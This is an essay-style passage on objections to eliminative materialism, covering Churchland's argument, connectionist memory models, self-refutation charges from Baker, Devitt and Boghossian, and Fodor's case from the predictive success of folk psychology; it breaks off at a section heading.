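# Objections to Eliminative Materialism: Self-Refutation, the Success of Folk Psychology, and Real Patterns

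## Eliminative materialism and the argument for it

Eliminative materialism, or eliminativism, is the view in the philosophy of mind that the everyday understanding of the mind is radically false, and that at least some of the mental states people ordinarily talk about do not exist. Philosophers have proposed versions of it for pain and for consciousness. William Lycan recounts that in the 1980s the debate shifted to beliefs, desires, hopes and intentions. Eliminativists about these states hold that no creature has ever had any of them.

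An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) illustrates what we would have to give up if eliminative materialism were true. John sees Betty driving towards a red traffic light and predicts that she will stop. He may reason that Betty believes it is safest to stop at red lights, that she desires to be safe, and that, other things being equal, people act to get what they desire, given what they believe. Beliefs, desires, hopes and fears are propositional attitudes, mental states that people describe with a verb and a "that" clause, as in "Betty hopes that the light will change." The clause gives the state's content, which is what the state is about and what makes a belief true or false and a desire fulfilled or unfulfilled. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by appeal to such states, together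 with the principles this practice relies on.

Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, stated several of these principles as laws. The one behind John's prediction is roughly that if a person desires that p, believes that if q then p, and can bring it about that q, then, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies, that person brings it about that q. The prediction follows when p is "Betty is safe" and q is "Betty stops". Churchland compared such laws with Newton's law that a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. The only structural difference he saw was that the blanks in folk psychology's laws are filled with propositions, related by logic, rather than with numbers, related by arithmetic. He thought folk psychology was "so obviously a theory" that philosophers should have noticed sooner.

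When scientists replace a theory, they may keep the things it described or conclude that those things never existed. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give examples of both outcomes from the study of heat. Physicists kept temperature because they could equate it with the mean kinetic energy of molecules. This is a reduction, in which scientists map the terms and laws of the old theory onto those of a more basic one. Earlier scientists had explained heat by an elastic fluid called caloric, but their successors concluded that it had never existed because nothing in the newer theory resembled it. Eliminativists expect scientists to reach the same conclusion about beliefs.

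### Churchland's argument

Churchland's case comes down to three steps. (To posit something is to assume that it exists in order to explain something else.)

1. The concept of belief belongs to an empirical theory, folk psychology.
2. That theory is probably radically false.
3. The things that a radically false theory posits do not exist.

If all three hold, there are probably no beliefs. Churchland argues at length for the first two steps and leaves the third mostly unspoken.

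Most people will resist step 1, because they do not seem to theorise about their own beliefs; they just notice them. Churchland replies that noticing a belief is a learned habit of applying concepts to one's inner states, and is no more reliable than those concepts. People were once certain, for example, that they saw the sphere of the stars turning overhead. The reply has its roots in a fable by Wilfrid Sellars, which Stich and Ravenscroft (1993) retell in *What is Folk Psychology?*. Sellars imagined ancestors with words only for public objects and behaviour. A genius named Jones, puzzled that his fellows act intelligently even when silent, proposes that inner episodes modelled on speech lie behind what they do. He teaches them to apply this theory to one another. Then he trains them to report their own "thoughts" without first checking their behaviour, applauding when the behaviour supports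 the report and frowning when it does not. They end up speaking of privileged access to their own minds, just as people do now. But if Jones's theory was a bad one, all their reports may be false. Nobody thinks this happened, but the fable is meant to show that people can describe their own minds sincerely and fluently and still be wrong throughout.

Step 2 rests on three complaints. One is about how much folk psychology leaves unexplained. Nobody can use it to say what sleep is for, what goes wrong in mental illness, how memory retrieves the relevant item so fast, why people differ in intelligence, or how an outfielder catches a fly ball on the run. Learning is the worst case, in Churchland's view. Folk psychologists can picture it only as storing and manipulating propositional attitudes, yet infants and animals learn without language, and a child has to learn how to handle propositional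 attitudes in the first place. (As Churchland notes, the philosopher Jerry Fodor would deny this, since Fodor thinks that cognition is sentence-like from birth.)

Churchland also objects to folk psychology's record. People once explained the wind by its anger and the river by its generosity, but over the last two or three thousand years they have restricted such explanations to humans and the higher animals. Even there, he argues, the theory has hardly progressed in at least twenty-five centuries. The ancient Greeks used essentially the same folk psychology, and people today are scarcely better than Sophocles at explaining conduct with it.

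Churchland considers folk psychology's isolation from the sciences its most serious problem. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory, physiology and neuroscience are growing together into a single account of the human animal, but belief and desire have no part in that account and no visible prospect of being reduced to it. This reminds him of how alchemy must have looked while chemistry was taking form.

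These complaints are not equally strong. The list of mysteries shows that folk psychology is incomplete, but Churchland concedes that such failures do not yet make it false. Its long stagnation is grounds for little more than suspicion. Its isolation matters most, because if neuroscientists reduced folk psychology, beliefs would survive even if the theory had long stagnated.

Even folk psychology's isolation from neuroscience does not settle whether beliefs exist, since some functionalists who firmly believe in them expect it too. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, and that many different materials could play it, so a failure to match neuroscience term by term does not trouble them. Churchland answers with a story about alchemy. Alchemists attributed the shine and the melting of metals to a spirit called mercury. Suppose an alchemist, faced with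 the new chemistry, had said that being "ensouled by mercury" is really a functional state: a disposition to reflect light, to liquefy under heat and so on, whatever the underlying matter. That move would have protected alchemy, and it would protect any other theory equally well. The story shows that calling belief a functional state is not enough to protect it, but it gives no independent reason to think that folk psychology is as bad as alchemy, which is the point in dispute.

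Churchland's conclusion is milder than his reputation suggests. He defines eliminative materialism as the thesis that completed neuroscience will displace the principles of folk psychology and the states it posits. But after reviewing the complaints against folk psychology, he calls it only "a serious candidate for outright elimination". He says nobody can insist on more at this stage, and he does not rule out a successful reduction. Lycan's impression is that no one accepts the doctrine without qualification, and that its supporters treat it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

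Step 3 looks doubtful when applied to other theories. Ptolemy was badly wrong about what planets are and how they move, but as Ramsey and colleagues point out, it would be absurd to say that Copernicus and Galileo showed that his planets do not exist. The step therefore depends on what counts as "radically" wrong, and Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling a radical failure from a lesser one. One has to judge whether anything in the new theory is enough like the old posit to count as the same thing.

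Stephen Stich, one of the three, soon lost confidence even in that. In *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), he observed that the move from "the theory is false" to "its objects do not exist" depends on what makes a word refer to something. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything the theory's users believe about them, then on a naive reading a few mistakes leave the word referring to nothing. Every current theory probably contains a few mistakes, so hardly anything would exist. Lycan prefers to suppose that "belief" points dimly to some inner state whose nature psychologists have yet to discover. People could then be wrong about a great deal and still have beliefs, but it becomes hard to explain why phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies gave off, is not just oxygen poorly described. Stich came to think that no theory of reference is correct for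 such cases, and that eliminativism is very likely neither true nor false.

### Memory without separate beliefs

An eliminativist could make step 3 less risky by showing that nothing in a good account of the mind resembles a belief. Stich's 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* partly supports this claim. People sort beliefs by content, and Stich argued that this sorting is vague, ignores differences that affect what a state causes, and breaks down with the very young and the mentally ill. His recommended alternative, the Syntactic Theory of the Mind, treats cognitive states as relations to mental sentences that psychologists identify by form alone. It leaves no place in cognitive science for the folk concept of belief. This doesn't show that there are no beliefs, since chairs and articles of clothing exist but have no place in science either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of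 Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* notes that Stich saw he needed something more.

Ramsey and colleagues argue more directly, starting from what people take for granted about beliefs. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough, and people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one he used, or whether he used both. Ramsey and colleagues call the underlying assumption propositional modularity, the assumption that attitudes are functionally separate states, each with its own content, which can cause other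 attitudes and behaviour.

They then built a small memory to which this assumption does not apply, a neural network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to judge 16 sentences, including "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false), until its output was above 0.9 for every truth and below 0.1 for every falsehood. The network also judged some new sentences correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". But no part of it stores the information that dogs have fur. Each connection strength helps to encode many sentences, and every answer depends on many connections at once. A second network, trained on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", differed from the first in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the extra sentence. It makes no sense to ask which stored sentence produced such a system's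 answer, though people do ask that about Clouseau.

The argument concludes only that if human memory is like this at the level of psychology, and not just in the underlying wiring, then there are no separate inner items that could be individual beliefs, and eliminativism is right. Ramsey and colleagues do not argue that human memory is like this. They also admit that finding a hidden item-by-item code in networks of this kind would seriously undermine their case.

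Andy Clark thought that we could identify the active belief without finding a separate item for it, by asking what the person would have done without that belief. A man who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled if he hadn't believed there had been a crash, but he would have dialled with or without the belief that cats have fur. Stich replied by returning to the Clouseau example. Suppose that Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same verdict, so Clark's test would wrongly count the train belief as inactive. This reply seems right, but it helps the eliminativist only if beliefs must act individually. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* also contains the blunter objection that physicists have not vindicated tables and chairs at the quantum level, yet no one infers that there are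 none.

### Whether folk psychology is a theory

Some philosophers would reject step 1 of the argument. Simulation theorists such as Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman think that John predicts Betty's behaviour by putting himself in her place. He feeds pretend beliefs and desires into his own decision-making and, instead of acting on the result, expects her to do what he would have done. Radu Bogdan (2015) regards commonsense psychology as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, not an early attempt at a science of the mind. If either account is correct, John is not using a theory, so neuroscientists have no false theory to overthrow.

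Stich once drew that conclusion from simulation theory himself, and Stich and Ravenscroft explain why he withdrew it. However John arrives at his predictions, he will agree that someone who believes that all scorpions are poisonous, and comes to believe that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to believe that the pet is poisonous. A philosopher can collect such judgements and systematise them into a theory, which may be false even if nobody has it in their head. But several equally simple systems may fit the same judgements, and then the eliminativist has no single target.

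The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on eliminativism gives a simpler reply that doesn't rely on a theory. Eliminativists need only claim that the concept of belief includes some requirements and that nothing comes close to meeting them. Cherubs presumably aren't part of any quasi-scientific theory, but that is no reason to think they might exist. This reply saves a weaker form of step 1, but the argument then depends on how much the concept requires. Ramsey and colleagues use a demanding concept of belief, and on a less demanding one their network might have beliefs after all.

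The three main objections target different parts of the argument. Lynne Rudder Baker attacks the conclusion directly, arguing that denying that beliefs exist is self-defeating. Horgan and Woodward reject step 2, as does Fodor. They think folk psychology is too successful, and depends too little on neuroscience, for Churchland's complaints to make it probably false. Daniel Dennett disputes the concept of belief that eliminativists use in step 1. He takes beliefs to be patterns in behaviour, which can be real even if nothing in the brain corresponds to them one to one.

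## Self-refutation: whether denying belief defeats itself

A common first response to eliminativism is that it defeats itself, because someone who announces that there are no beliefs seems to be stating a belief. People who respond this way may mean any of three charges, and each needs its own answer.

One charge is that the sentence "There are no beliefs" contradicts itself. Taken alone, the sentence describes a way things could be, since it was true of the Earth before there were any animals. A second charge is that anyone who sincerely asserts the sentence shows it to be false, as a person does who says aloud, "Nobody is speaking." A third is that nobody could have a reason to accept eliminativism. If having a reason means holding some beliefs that support others, there can be no reasons without beliefs. That would not prove that beliefs exist, but it would mean that nobody could rationally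 bet on eliminativism, which is what its supporters say they are doing.

### The simple argument

Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism About Content*, sets out the charge about sincere assertion in four steps:

1. An eliminativist sincerely says, "There are no beliefs."
2. Therefore the eliminativist believes that there are no beliefs.
3. Therefore eliminativists have to accept that some beliefs exist.
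4. Therefore eliminativism is incoherent.

Devitt thinks the evidence strongly favours the existence of beliefs, but he objects that step 2 begs the question by using as a premise something the opponent already denies. An eliminativist who rejects all talk of belief will not call her own state a belief. She will say that some other state underlies her words. One might reply that step 2 follows from step 1, because speaking sincerely just means saying what one believes. In that case she can reject step 1. She will agree that she said the words and was not lying or joking, but promise to explain this without appealing to belief.

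The eliminativist doesn't have to fall silent either. "Talking is one thing, the folk theory of talking another," Devitt writes, and people can talk without holding the theory. Devitt thinks that eliminativists do need a very strong argument against folk psychology, because many scientific theories rely on talk of beliefs too. They also need another way to describe, explain and predict what people say and do. In his view no eliminativist has come close to providing either, and this makes eliminativism implausible. He objects only to inferring that it is therefore incoherent.

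### The denier of vital spirit

Churchland had already answered a version of the charge based on meaning. His critics argued that "There are no beliefs" is mere noise unless the speaker is expressing a belief, intends to communicate and knows the grammar of the language. If eliminativism were true, these states would not exist, so the sentence would be meaningless and therefore not true. Churchland replied that this argument depends on a theory of meaning that takes folk psychology for granted, and that anyone who finds the result absurd can reject that theory instead of eliminativism.

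Paul Churchland illustrated the point with a parody he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people held that living things differ from dead ones by containing a substance called vital spirit. If someone denies this, a vitalist might answer that the denial refutes itself, because if it were true, the speaker would have no vital spirit and so would be dead, and his words would be meaningless. The argument plainly fails because it assumes that only vital spirit could make a speaker alive. The Churchlands think their critics likewise assume that only beliefs could make an utterance meaningful.

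Someone who denies vital spirit today can explain what being alive consists in by describing metabolism, cell division and so on, but eliminativists have no comparable account of what asserting something consists in. This difference matters less than it seems, because nobody in the seventeenth century knew this biology either, and those who denied vital spirit were still coherent and turned out to be right.

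But even then, both sides could tell from the speaker's breath, warmth and movement that he was alive, without mentioning vital spirit. They could agree on that fact while disagreeing about its explanation. Eliminativists may lack such common ground, because it is less clear that anyone can identify an assertion without mentioning what the speaker thinks or means. Devitt lets the eliminativist use words such as "talk", "theory" and "reject" because nobody has shown that they presuppose truth or reference. If they do, he says, she will have to replace them too.

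### Baker's stronger version

Lynne Rudder Baker pressed this point in *Saving Belief* (1987), whose seventh chapter is titled "The Threat of Cognitive Suicide". Victor Reppert thinks she was the first to develop the charge in a way that takes account of the eliminativist's promise of a replacement (*The Self-Refutation Argument Against Eliminativism*, 2006). Baker asks what the replacement would have to do.

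She argues that if no mental state has content, rational acceptance, assertion and truth are all at risk. People accept a conclusion rationally when they see that the premises support it, and whether the premises support it depends on what they mean. If the mental states of Churchland's readers have no content, his arguments may change their brains, but it is unclear in what sense they could convince anyone. Assertion is at risk because people ordinarily distinguish it from noise by what the speaker means. Truth is at risk because a claim is true when things are as it represents them, and without content nothing represents anything.

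Reppert reports that Baker sets three conditions for an account of assertion that does not appeal to the content of mental states. It must distinguish assertions from the other sounds people make, distinguish asserting one thing from asserting another, and allow for the difference between sincere assertion and lying.

In 1981 Churchland had sketched some possible successors to belief. In one story, neuroscientists describe brain states as "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions, and any sentence that a speaker would confidently assent to is a one-dimensional projection of such a solid. In another, people adopt a new system of communication whose strings, which he calls "übersatzen", are neither true nor false. He admits that these stories lack substance, and he means them only to make people less attached to familiar ideas. They don't meet Baker's conditions, and the first even relies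 on "confident assent", which is close to what she wants explained.

Barbara Hannan argues that anyone who grants that people think and act rationally has already accepted that ordinary psychological explanations apply to them, so ordinary psychology cannot be entirely mistaken. Crispin Wright (1993) endorses this argument in *Eliminative Materialism*. An eliminativist could reply that the concept of rationality needs a successor too, but Wright objects that nobody has given even a rudimentary idea of how people could manage without the present concepts.

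Baker's position is unusual because she shares Churchland's doubts about reducing belief. She argues in the first half of her book that nobody can reduce concepts such as belief to concepts that do not involve content. Churchland counted the poor prospects of reducing belief to neuroscience as a mark against the concept. But Baker argues that people cannot do without the concept in any of their inquiries, so it needs no foundation in physicalism, the doctrine that everything real is ultimately physical.

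The self-refutation charge doesn't adequately support this step from "indispensable" to "in good order". Navigators still find their position by pretending that the stars are fixed to a sphere, though no such sphere exists. But they can explain in other terms why the pretence works, and nobody can yet do that for belief. Devitt thinks that much of Baker's discussion makes a good case that eliminativism is implausible, but that she goes wrong when she concludes from this that it is incoherent.

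### A lie, a slip and an honest mistake

Baker's condition about lying is specific enough to test. Suppose Ann tells Tom, "The last train has gone." She may be sincere, she may be lying because she wants him to stay the night, or she may have said "train" when she meant "bus". People ordinarily tell these cases apart by what Ann believes and intends.

In the draft *Eliminativism and Reading One's Own Mind* (2022), Parent, who is agnostic about eliminativism, offers definitions that an eliminativist could use instead. On these, a person "upholds" a sentence if she is disposed to utter it under Normal conditions. Parent takes the capitalised word from Ruth Millikan, who uses it for the conditions that explain why something persists, however rare they are. For example, most sperm never fertilise an egg, but bodies keep producing them because a few do. Similarly, speakers keep using "The last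 train has gone" because hearers can learn about trains from it, much as they learn the temperature from a thermometer. Lies, actors' lines and slips of the tongue do not help to explain this, so they fall outside Normal conditions.

An eliminativist could then describe Ann without mentioning what she believes or means. When she is sincere, she utters a sentence she upholds. When she lies, she upholds "The last train has not gone" and utters the opposite. When she makes a slip, she upholds "The last bus has gone", and she would correct herself if she heard a recording.

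An honest mistake is harder to handle. Suppose Ann misread the timetable and the train is still at the platform. Tom can learn no more about trains from her mistake than he could from a lie, so it is unclear why her utterance should count as Normal when a lie would not. An eliminativist might look at what Ann would do herself. If she were honestly mistaken, she would not run for the train. But she would not run for it either if she had no desire to go home. Eliminativists want to replace desire too, so they cannot replace belief first and leave desire for later.

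The condition about asserting one thing and not another causes more trouble. Parent's definitions apply to strings of words. A Frenchwoman who says "Le dernier train est parti" asserts the same thing as Ann but utters a different string. To group the two strings together, an eliminativist could point out that the departure of last trains helps to explain why both stay in use. Parent suggests treating this as an explanation of why the sounds spread rather than of what they mean. But sorting sounds by the circumstances that keep them in use looks a lot like sorting them by content.

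Another eliminativist answered Reppert differently, drawing on Churchland's later work. On this view, the brain contains maps that can fit the world well or badly without containing any propositions, and someone lies by saying something that conflicts with a map that fits. Reppert replied that if these maps pick out propositions well enough for us to tell one assertion from another, they are beliefs, whatever they look like in the brain. If they don't, he argued, they can't explain what lying is.

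The eliminativist could fairly answer that a street map of San Diego can be accurate without stating anything. But the map still represents San Diego, and can do so inaccurately, so it has content in a broad sense. The reply may therefore help Churchland, whose target is propositional attitudes, but it does not help an eliminativist who denies that anything has content.

### Boghossian on truth and falsity

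In "The Status of Content" (1990), Paul Boghossian gives a more technical argument against that wider denial. He takes the core of content to be a truth condition, the condition under which something is true. He says that arguments against content in the mind count equally against content in language, and Rosenberg concedes this in *How to be an Eliminativist* (2022). So the eliminativist has to say something about sentences like "S has truth condition p", where S is some other sentence.

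One option is to call all such sentences false. Littlejohn (2009) notes in a review of Boghossian's *Content and Justification* that a false sentence has a truth condition, which the world fails to meet. The eliminativist therefore ends up holding that these sentences both have truth conditions and lack them.

The other option is non-factualism, the view that such sentences do not state facts at all. A. J. Ayer held this about ethics. He thought that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole it, and adds something like a tone of horror. Boghossian's argument against non-factualism about content depends on what "true" means. On a deflationary view, to call "Snow is white" true is only to say that snow is white, and "true" does not name a property that sentences have. The word is still useful, for instance to someone who wants to endorse everything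 in a long article without repeating it. On a robust view, truth is a real property, such as correspondence to the facts. Miraglia (1995), in *A Note on Truth, Deflationism and Irrealism*, reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

1. If truth is deflationary, every meaningful declarative sentence has a truth condition, simply because someone could assert it.
2. Non-factualists say that some meaningful declarative sentences have no truth condition, so they need robust truth.
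3. Whether a sentence is true depends on its truth condition and on the facts.
4. If there is no fact about what its truth condition is, there is no fact about whether it is true, so truth is not a robust property.

The non-factualist about content therefore needs truth to be robust and also has to deny that it is.

Devitt answers the first half of Boghossian's argument by separating the two kinds of truth. Eliminativists deny that any sentence has a robust truth condition. They can also say, without contradiction, that it is false in the deflationary sense that a sentence has one, because this only restates their view. According to Devitt and Rey (1991), in *Transcending Transcendentalism*, Boghossian later conceded this point but argued that eliminativists still cannot avoid the non-factualist claims. Devitt and Rey reply that one can deny that any sentence is robustly true without supposing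 that there is a property of robust truth. Similarly, an atheist can deny that anything is divine without supposing that there is a property of divinity.

Devitt also describes an "austere" eliminativist who gives up the words "true" and "false". She can still assert any sentence and criticise other people's claims as, for example, disconfirmed.

Miraglia also thinks that non-factualists can escape Boghossian's argument, but doubts that the contrast between robust and deflationary truth conditions is as clear as Devitt needs. The truth condition of "Snow is white" is that snow is white, and it is hard to see what a robust version would add. If a robust version adds nothing, it is also harder to say what the eliminativist is denying.

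An eliminativist who escapes the contradiction must still explain why Tom learns about trains from Ann. According to Devitt, deflationary truth cannot help, because it explains nothing about language. The eliminativist would need a semantics, or theory of how language works, that does not rely on robust truth and reference. Devitt and Rey call the lack of one a serious problem for eliminativists, and Boghossian's puzzles minor by comparison. But they deny that philosophers can settle the matter without evidence, because if people have thoughts with truth conditions, that is a substantial fact about the world.

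This verdict on the charge of contradiction seems right, and some of eliminativism's opponents are also wary of the self-refutation arguments. Lycan lists "cognitive suicide" among the objections he does not rely on in arguing against eliminativism.

### Later attempts to press the charge and to answer it

In *Yes, Eliminative Materialism Is Self-Defeating*, Slagle (2020) argues that nobody can defend or even contemplate eliminativism without first using the categories that eliminativists want to replace. He rejects the Churchlands' complaint that the self-refutation charge begs the question, and William Ramsey's suggestion that it reduces to other objections. How much Slagle's point proves depends on what "using" a category involves. Mathematicians often assume a claim to show that it leads to a contradiction, and eliminativists can use the word "belief" in the same way. If Slagle means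 that anyone who argues must really have beliefs, eliminativists will reply that this is the point in dispute.

Rosenberg, who denies that anything in the brain has content, agrees with Devitt that eliminativists need a whole new approach to language, and he looks for it in Brian Skyrms's work on signalling. In Skyrms's models, senders and receivers begin by acting at random. Natural selection or simple learning then favours the signals that lead to successful joint action. Even microbes can end up with a working signalling system. The "information" in a signal is only its effect on probabilities. These models show that signallers can coordinate without beliefs, but they do not yet explain the difference between Ann's lie and her honest mistake.

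Rosenberg also sees that deflationary truth leaves eliminativists unable to say what makes neuroscience better than folk psychology. He proposes to call theories "eurt" if they have whatever real property explains why some theories predict well and keep improving, and "eslaf" if they have the property that explains why others do not. Scientists can work out later what these properties are. This gives eliminativists a possible answer to the charge that nobody could have a reason to accept their view, since they could prefer neuroscience for its predictions. But a prediction succeeds when things turn out as predicted, so predictive success seems to depend on content again. Rosenberg would need to explain it without relying on the content of predictions.

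### Belief as a useful fiction

Some philosophers agree with eliminativists that there are no beliefs but want to keep talking as if there were. Joyce, in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide*, examines this view, called fictionalism, without endorsing it. A fictionalist might take "Mary believes that it is raining" to mean "According to folk psychology, Mary believes that it is raining", which can be true even if folk psychology is false. Or they might advise people to make-believe that Mary has beliefs, because the pretence is useful.

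Joyce thinks the Churchlands' parody defeats the ordinary charge of cognitive suicide, but that fictionalists about belief have a worse problem. Eliminativists say that there are no beliefs, but their theory doesn't include the claim that anyone should *believe* this. Fictionalists about belief recommend make-believe, which is a mental state and appears to be a propositional attitude of just the kind they reject. Fictionalists about morality or mathematics avoid this problem because they can recommend make-believe without mentioning anything moral or mathematical.

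Joyce considers replacing belief with "acceptance", a less demanding attitude that might survive the eliminativist's criticisms. But then people would also merely accept that gold has atomic number 79 and that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, so the fictionalist's attitude to folk psychology would be no different from anyone's attitude to any other claim they accept.

Joyce prefers another way out. Let B be the brain state people are in when folk psychologists would say that they believe something, and M the state they are in when folk psychologists would say that they make-believe it. The fictionalist can then advise people to be in state M, not state B, towards "Mary has beliefs". Defining B this way does not make it a belief, just as women accused of witchcraft were not witches, even if they had something distinctive in common, such as being a threat to powerful men. Joyce admits that fictionalism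 as usually stated, taken literally, defeats itself. He thinks that a view in the same spirit survives if "belief" and "make-believe" are used as convenient stand-ins for brain states that nobody can yet describe, much as an anthropologist may call things "tapu" without believing in tapu.

The same device would let any eliminativist speak without self-refutation. But at present nobody can identify B except by asking when folk psychologists would speak of belief. If B turns out to be a single kind of state that varies with what people say they believe and leads them to act accordingly, a realist will say that neuroscientists have found belief. Joyce grants that some philosophers would identify B with belief. An eliminativist who disagrees has to show that B differs from belief as much as those women differed from witches.

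## The success of folk psychology as evidence for beliefs

Even if eliminativists can state their view without contradiction, ordinary life seems to provide strong evidence against it. People predict one another all day, mostly by considering what others believe and want, and they are usually right. The argument from this success runs as follows:

1. People who use folk psychology reliably predict what others will do.
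2. The best explanation of this is that folk psychology is roughly true.
3. If folk psychology is roughly true, people have beliefs and desires.
4. So people probably have beliefs and desires.

Churchland grants step 1. In his 1981 paper he calls ordinary people's success at explaining and predicting one another remarkable. He resists step 2, because a false theory can look successful. For example, in 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out that the efficiency of a heat engine has an upper limit, even though he thought of heat as a fluid called caloric.

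Physicists could drop the fluid and keep Carnot's result because the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. The successes of folk psychology would be like Carnot's if people could drop beliefs and desires and keep the predictions, but at present they can't. If John leaves out what Betty believes and wants, he has no prediction about the red light.

Simulation theorists explain folk psychology's success differently. John may predict Betty's behavior well because his mind works like hers, whether or not he has a true theory of either mind. But he still has to choose which pretend beliefs and desires to feed into his own decision-making, and his predictions get worse if he chooses badly. This suggests that describing Betty in terms of beliefs and desires captures something real about her, though it gives weaker support to folk psychology's general principles.

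### An appointment made by telephone

Jerry Fodor defends step 2 in the first chapter of *Psychosemantics* (1987), which appears in Bermúdez's anthology *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006). A stranger in Arizona telephones Fodor in New York and asks whether he would like to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says that he will be on the 3 p.m. flight. They have no further contact, yet days later Fodor gets off a plane thousands of miles away and the stranger is there to meet him. If Fodor doesn't turn up, the most likely reason is a problem with the airline. Mechanics, the best science of middle-sized objects, doesn't help predict where his body will be that day. Fodor thinks people overlook such successes because they are so common, while the failures happen in public and cause trouble.

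Fodor uses an example from *A Midsummer Night's Dream* to argue that folk psychology is more than a stock of proverbs. Hermia finds that Lysander has left her alone in a wood at night, and suspects that Demetrius has murdered him. She isn't relying on a rule that rivals in love kill each other, since no such rule is even roughly true. She reasons that Lysander loves her and so would not have left willingly, that Demetrius wants his rival out of the way, and that people try to get what they want by means they believe will work. Her suspicion is wrong, because a fairy has interfered, but to reach it she has to combine several principles about states she cannot see. Sayings such as "red at night, sailor's delight" only link one visible thing to another, and they don't work very well. This difference matters for step 2 because a long list of separate rules might succeed if people had adjusted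 each one to familiar cases. That is harder to believe of a few principles that people combine in new ways to predict what strangers will do.

Some philosophers object that folk psychology's principles predict nothing, because they hold only "other things being equal". A man who says "I'll be at your airport on the 3 p.m. flight" usually intends to be there, but not if he is lying or talking in his sleep. The principle is false without the hedge, but adding it may seem to leave only the claim that he intends to be there unless he doesn't. Fodor compares the principle with a truth of geology, that a meandering river erodes its outside bank. This also fails if the river freezes or somebody builds a dam, yet nobody thinks it is empty. Geologists can't list the exceptions in their own vocabulary, since "dam" is not a geological term, but people can explain each exception in other terms when it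 comes up. Fodor expects the same of psychology, where a neurologist might explain why a patient no longer recognises familiar objects. He thinks only basic physics can do without such hedges.

The comparison shows that a hedged principle can still be informative, although Fodor admits that explaining how is "a long story" and doesn't tell it. The comparison helps less with Churchland's worry that folk psychology is isolated from the sciences, because scientists already know how rivers, ice and dams fit into physics but don't know how belief does.

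Fodor also claims that people have no alternative to folk psychology. To replace it, someone would need non-psychological descriptions of what Fodor said on the telephone and of his arrival, and at least a rough generalisation linking the two. Describing the sounds won't do, because no acoustic property is common to all utterances of the same word. Describing movements won't do either, because which movement counts as a burnt child avoiding the fire depends on where the child and the fire are. A complete physics would presumably cover every motion in the child's body, but its laws would not mention children or avoidance.

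Fodor concedes in a note that a theory could be both indispensable and false, so the lack of an alternative to folk psychology does not prove that it is true. The lack of an alternative does support step 2 indirectly, because the best explanation is the one that is better than the others available, and eliminativists have no other explanation of how the two men came to meet.

### The language of thought

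Fodor also wants to show that scientists could find states that deserve to be called beliefs. He stipulates that a psychological theory recognises beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions:

- They have content.
- They have causes and effects.
- The principles of folk psychology are largely true of them.

He admits he doesn't know how much of folk psychology has to be true: "some of it at a minimum; lots of it by preference." He is happy to learn that much of the mind is unconscious or unlearned, contrary to common sense.

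The same state has to meet all three conditions. Hamlet's belief that Claudius killed his father is true because of how his father died, and the same belief causes him to treat Gertrude badly. What a belief causes also tends to fit its content. Hamlet's belief that Claudius killed his father causes him to believe that somebody killed his father, which follows logically. When Sherlock Holmes tells Watson how he came to suspect that a doctor had used a snake as a murder weapon, his account of his own thoughts is also an argument that the doctor did it.

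It is hard to see how a brain could work like this, since neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals and not to what anything means. Fodor's solution is the language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols in the brain. He states it as two claims:

1. For any attitude that an organism O can have towards a proposition P, there is a computational relation R and a mental symbol that means that P, such that O has the attitude if and only if O stands in R to the symbol.
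2. Mental processes are causal sequences of such symbols.

On this theory, to believe that it will rain is to have a symbol meaning "it will rain" in one's "belief box", and to hope that it will rain is to have the same symbol in one's "hope box". The boxes are shorthand for the different causal roles of believing and hoping. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* agrees that the theory, if true, would vindicate folk psychology scientifically.

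Computers show how the symbols could have the right effects. Suppose a machine follows the rule that whenever it contains a string of the form "A and B", it writes down A. The machine responds only to the string's form, but if the first string is true, the second must be true too. Logicians have found that such rules can reproduce a great many valid inferences, though not all. If the brain is such a machine, a symbol's form determines its effects, and these effects suit the symbol's content because the rules for manipulating forms parallel inferences based on meaning.

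Stich, whose Syntactic Theory of the Mind leaves content out, objects that if the machinery responds only to form, psychologists could describe the forms and ignore what they mean. Fodor replies that scientists usually state a law in one vocabulary and describe the mechanism behind it in another. The law about meandering rivers mentions banks and bends, for example, while the mechanism involves water moving grains of soil. In the same way, he thinks, the laws of psychology mention content even though the mechanisms are computational. If psychologists dropped content, they could no longer say that thoughts tend to cause other thoughts that they support.

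Fodor allows some exceptions to his first claim. He asks only that the theory hold in central cases, much as chemists were right to identify water with H2O even though the Charles River isn't pure H2O. A person may believe many consequences of what they think without having a symbol for each one. But whenever a thought plays a part in a mental process, a symbol must explicitly represent its content. If not, Fodor says, his theory is false.

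This makes the hypothesis depend on what scientists find. If human memory works like the network that Ramsey and colleagues trained, in which no part stores any one sentence, Fodor may be wrong about how people store beliefs. Beliefs would then lose the scientific support he offers, but they could still exist, because the argument from success has no premise about symbols. Fodor also argued that his approach was the only available theory of mental processes not known to be false. That argument has weakened since 1987, because engineers have trained neural networks to carry out long chains of reasoning without building in rules of inference. Such networks may, however, have learned something like Fodor's symbols.

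### Horgan and Woodward's replies to Churchland

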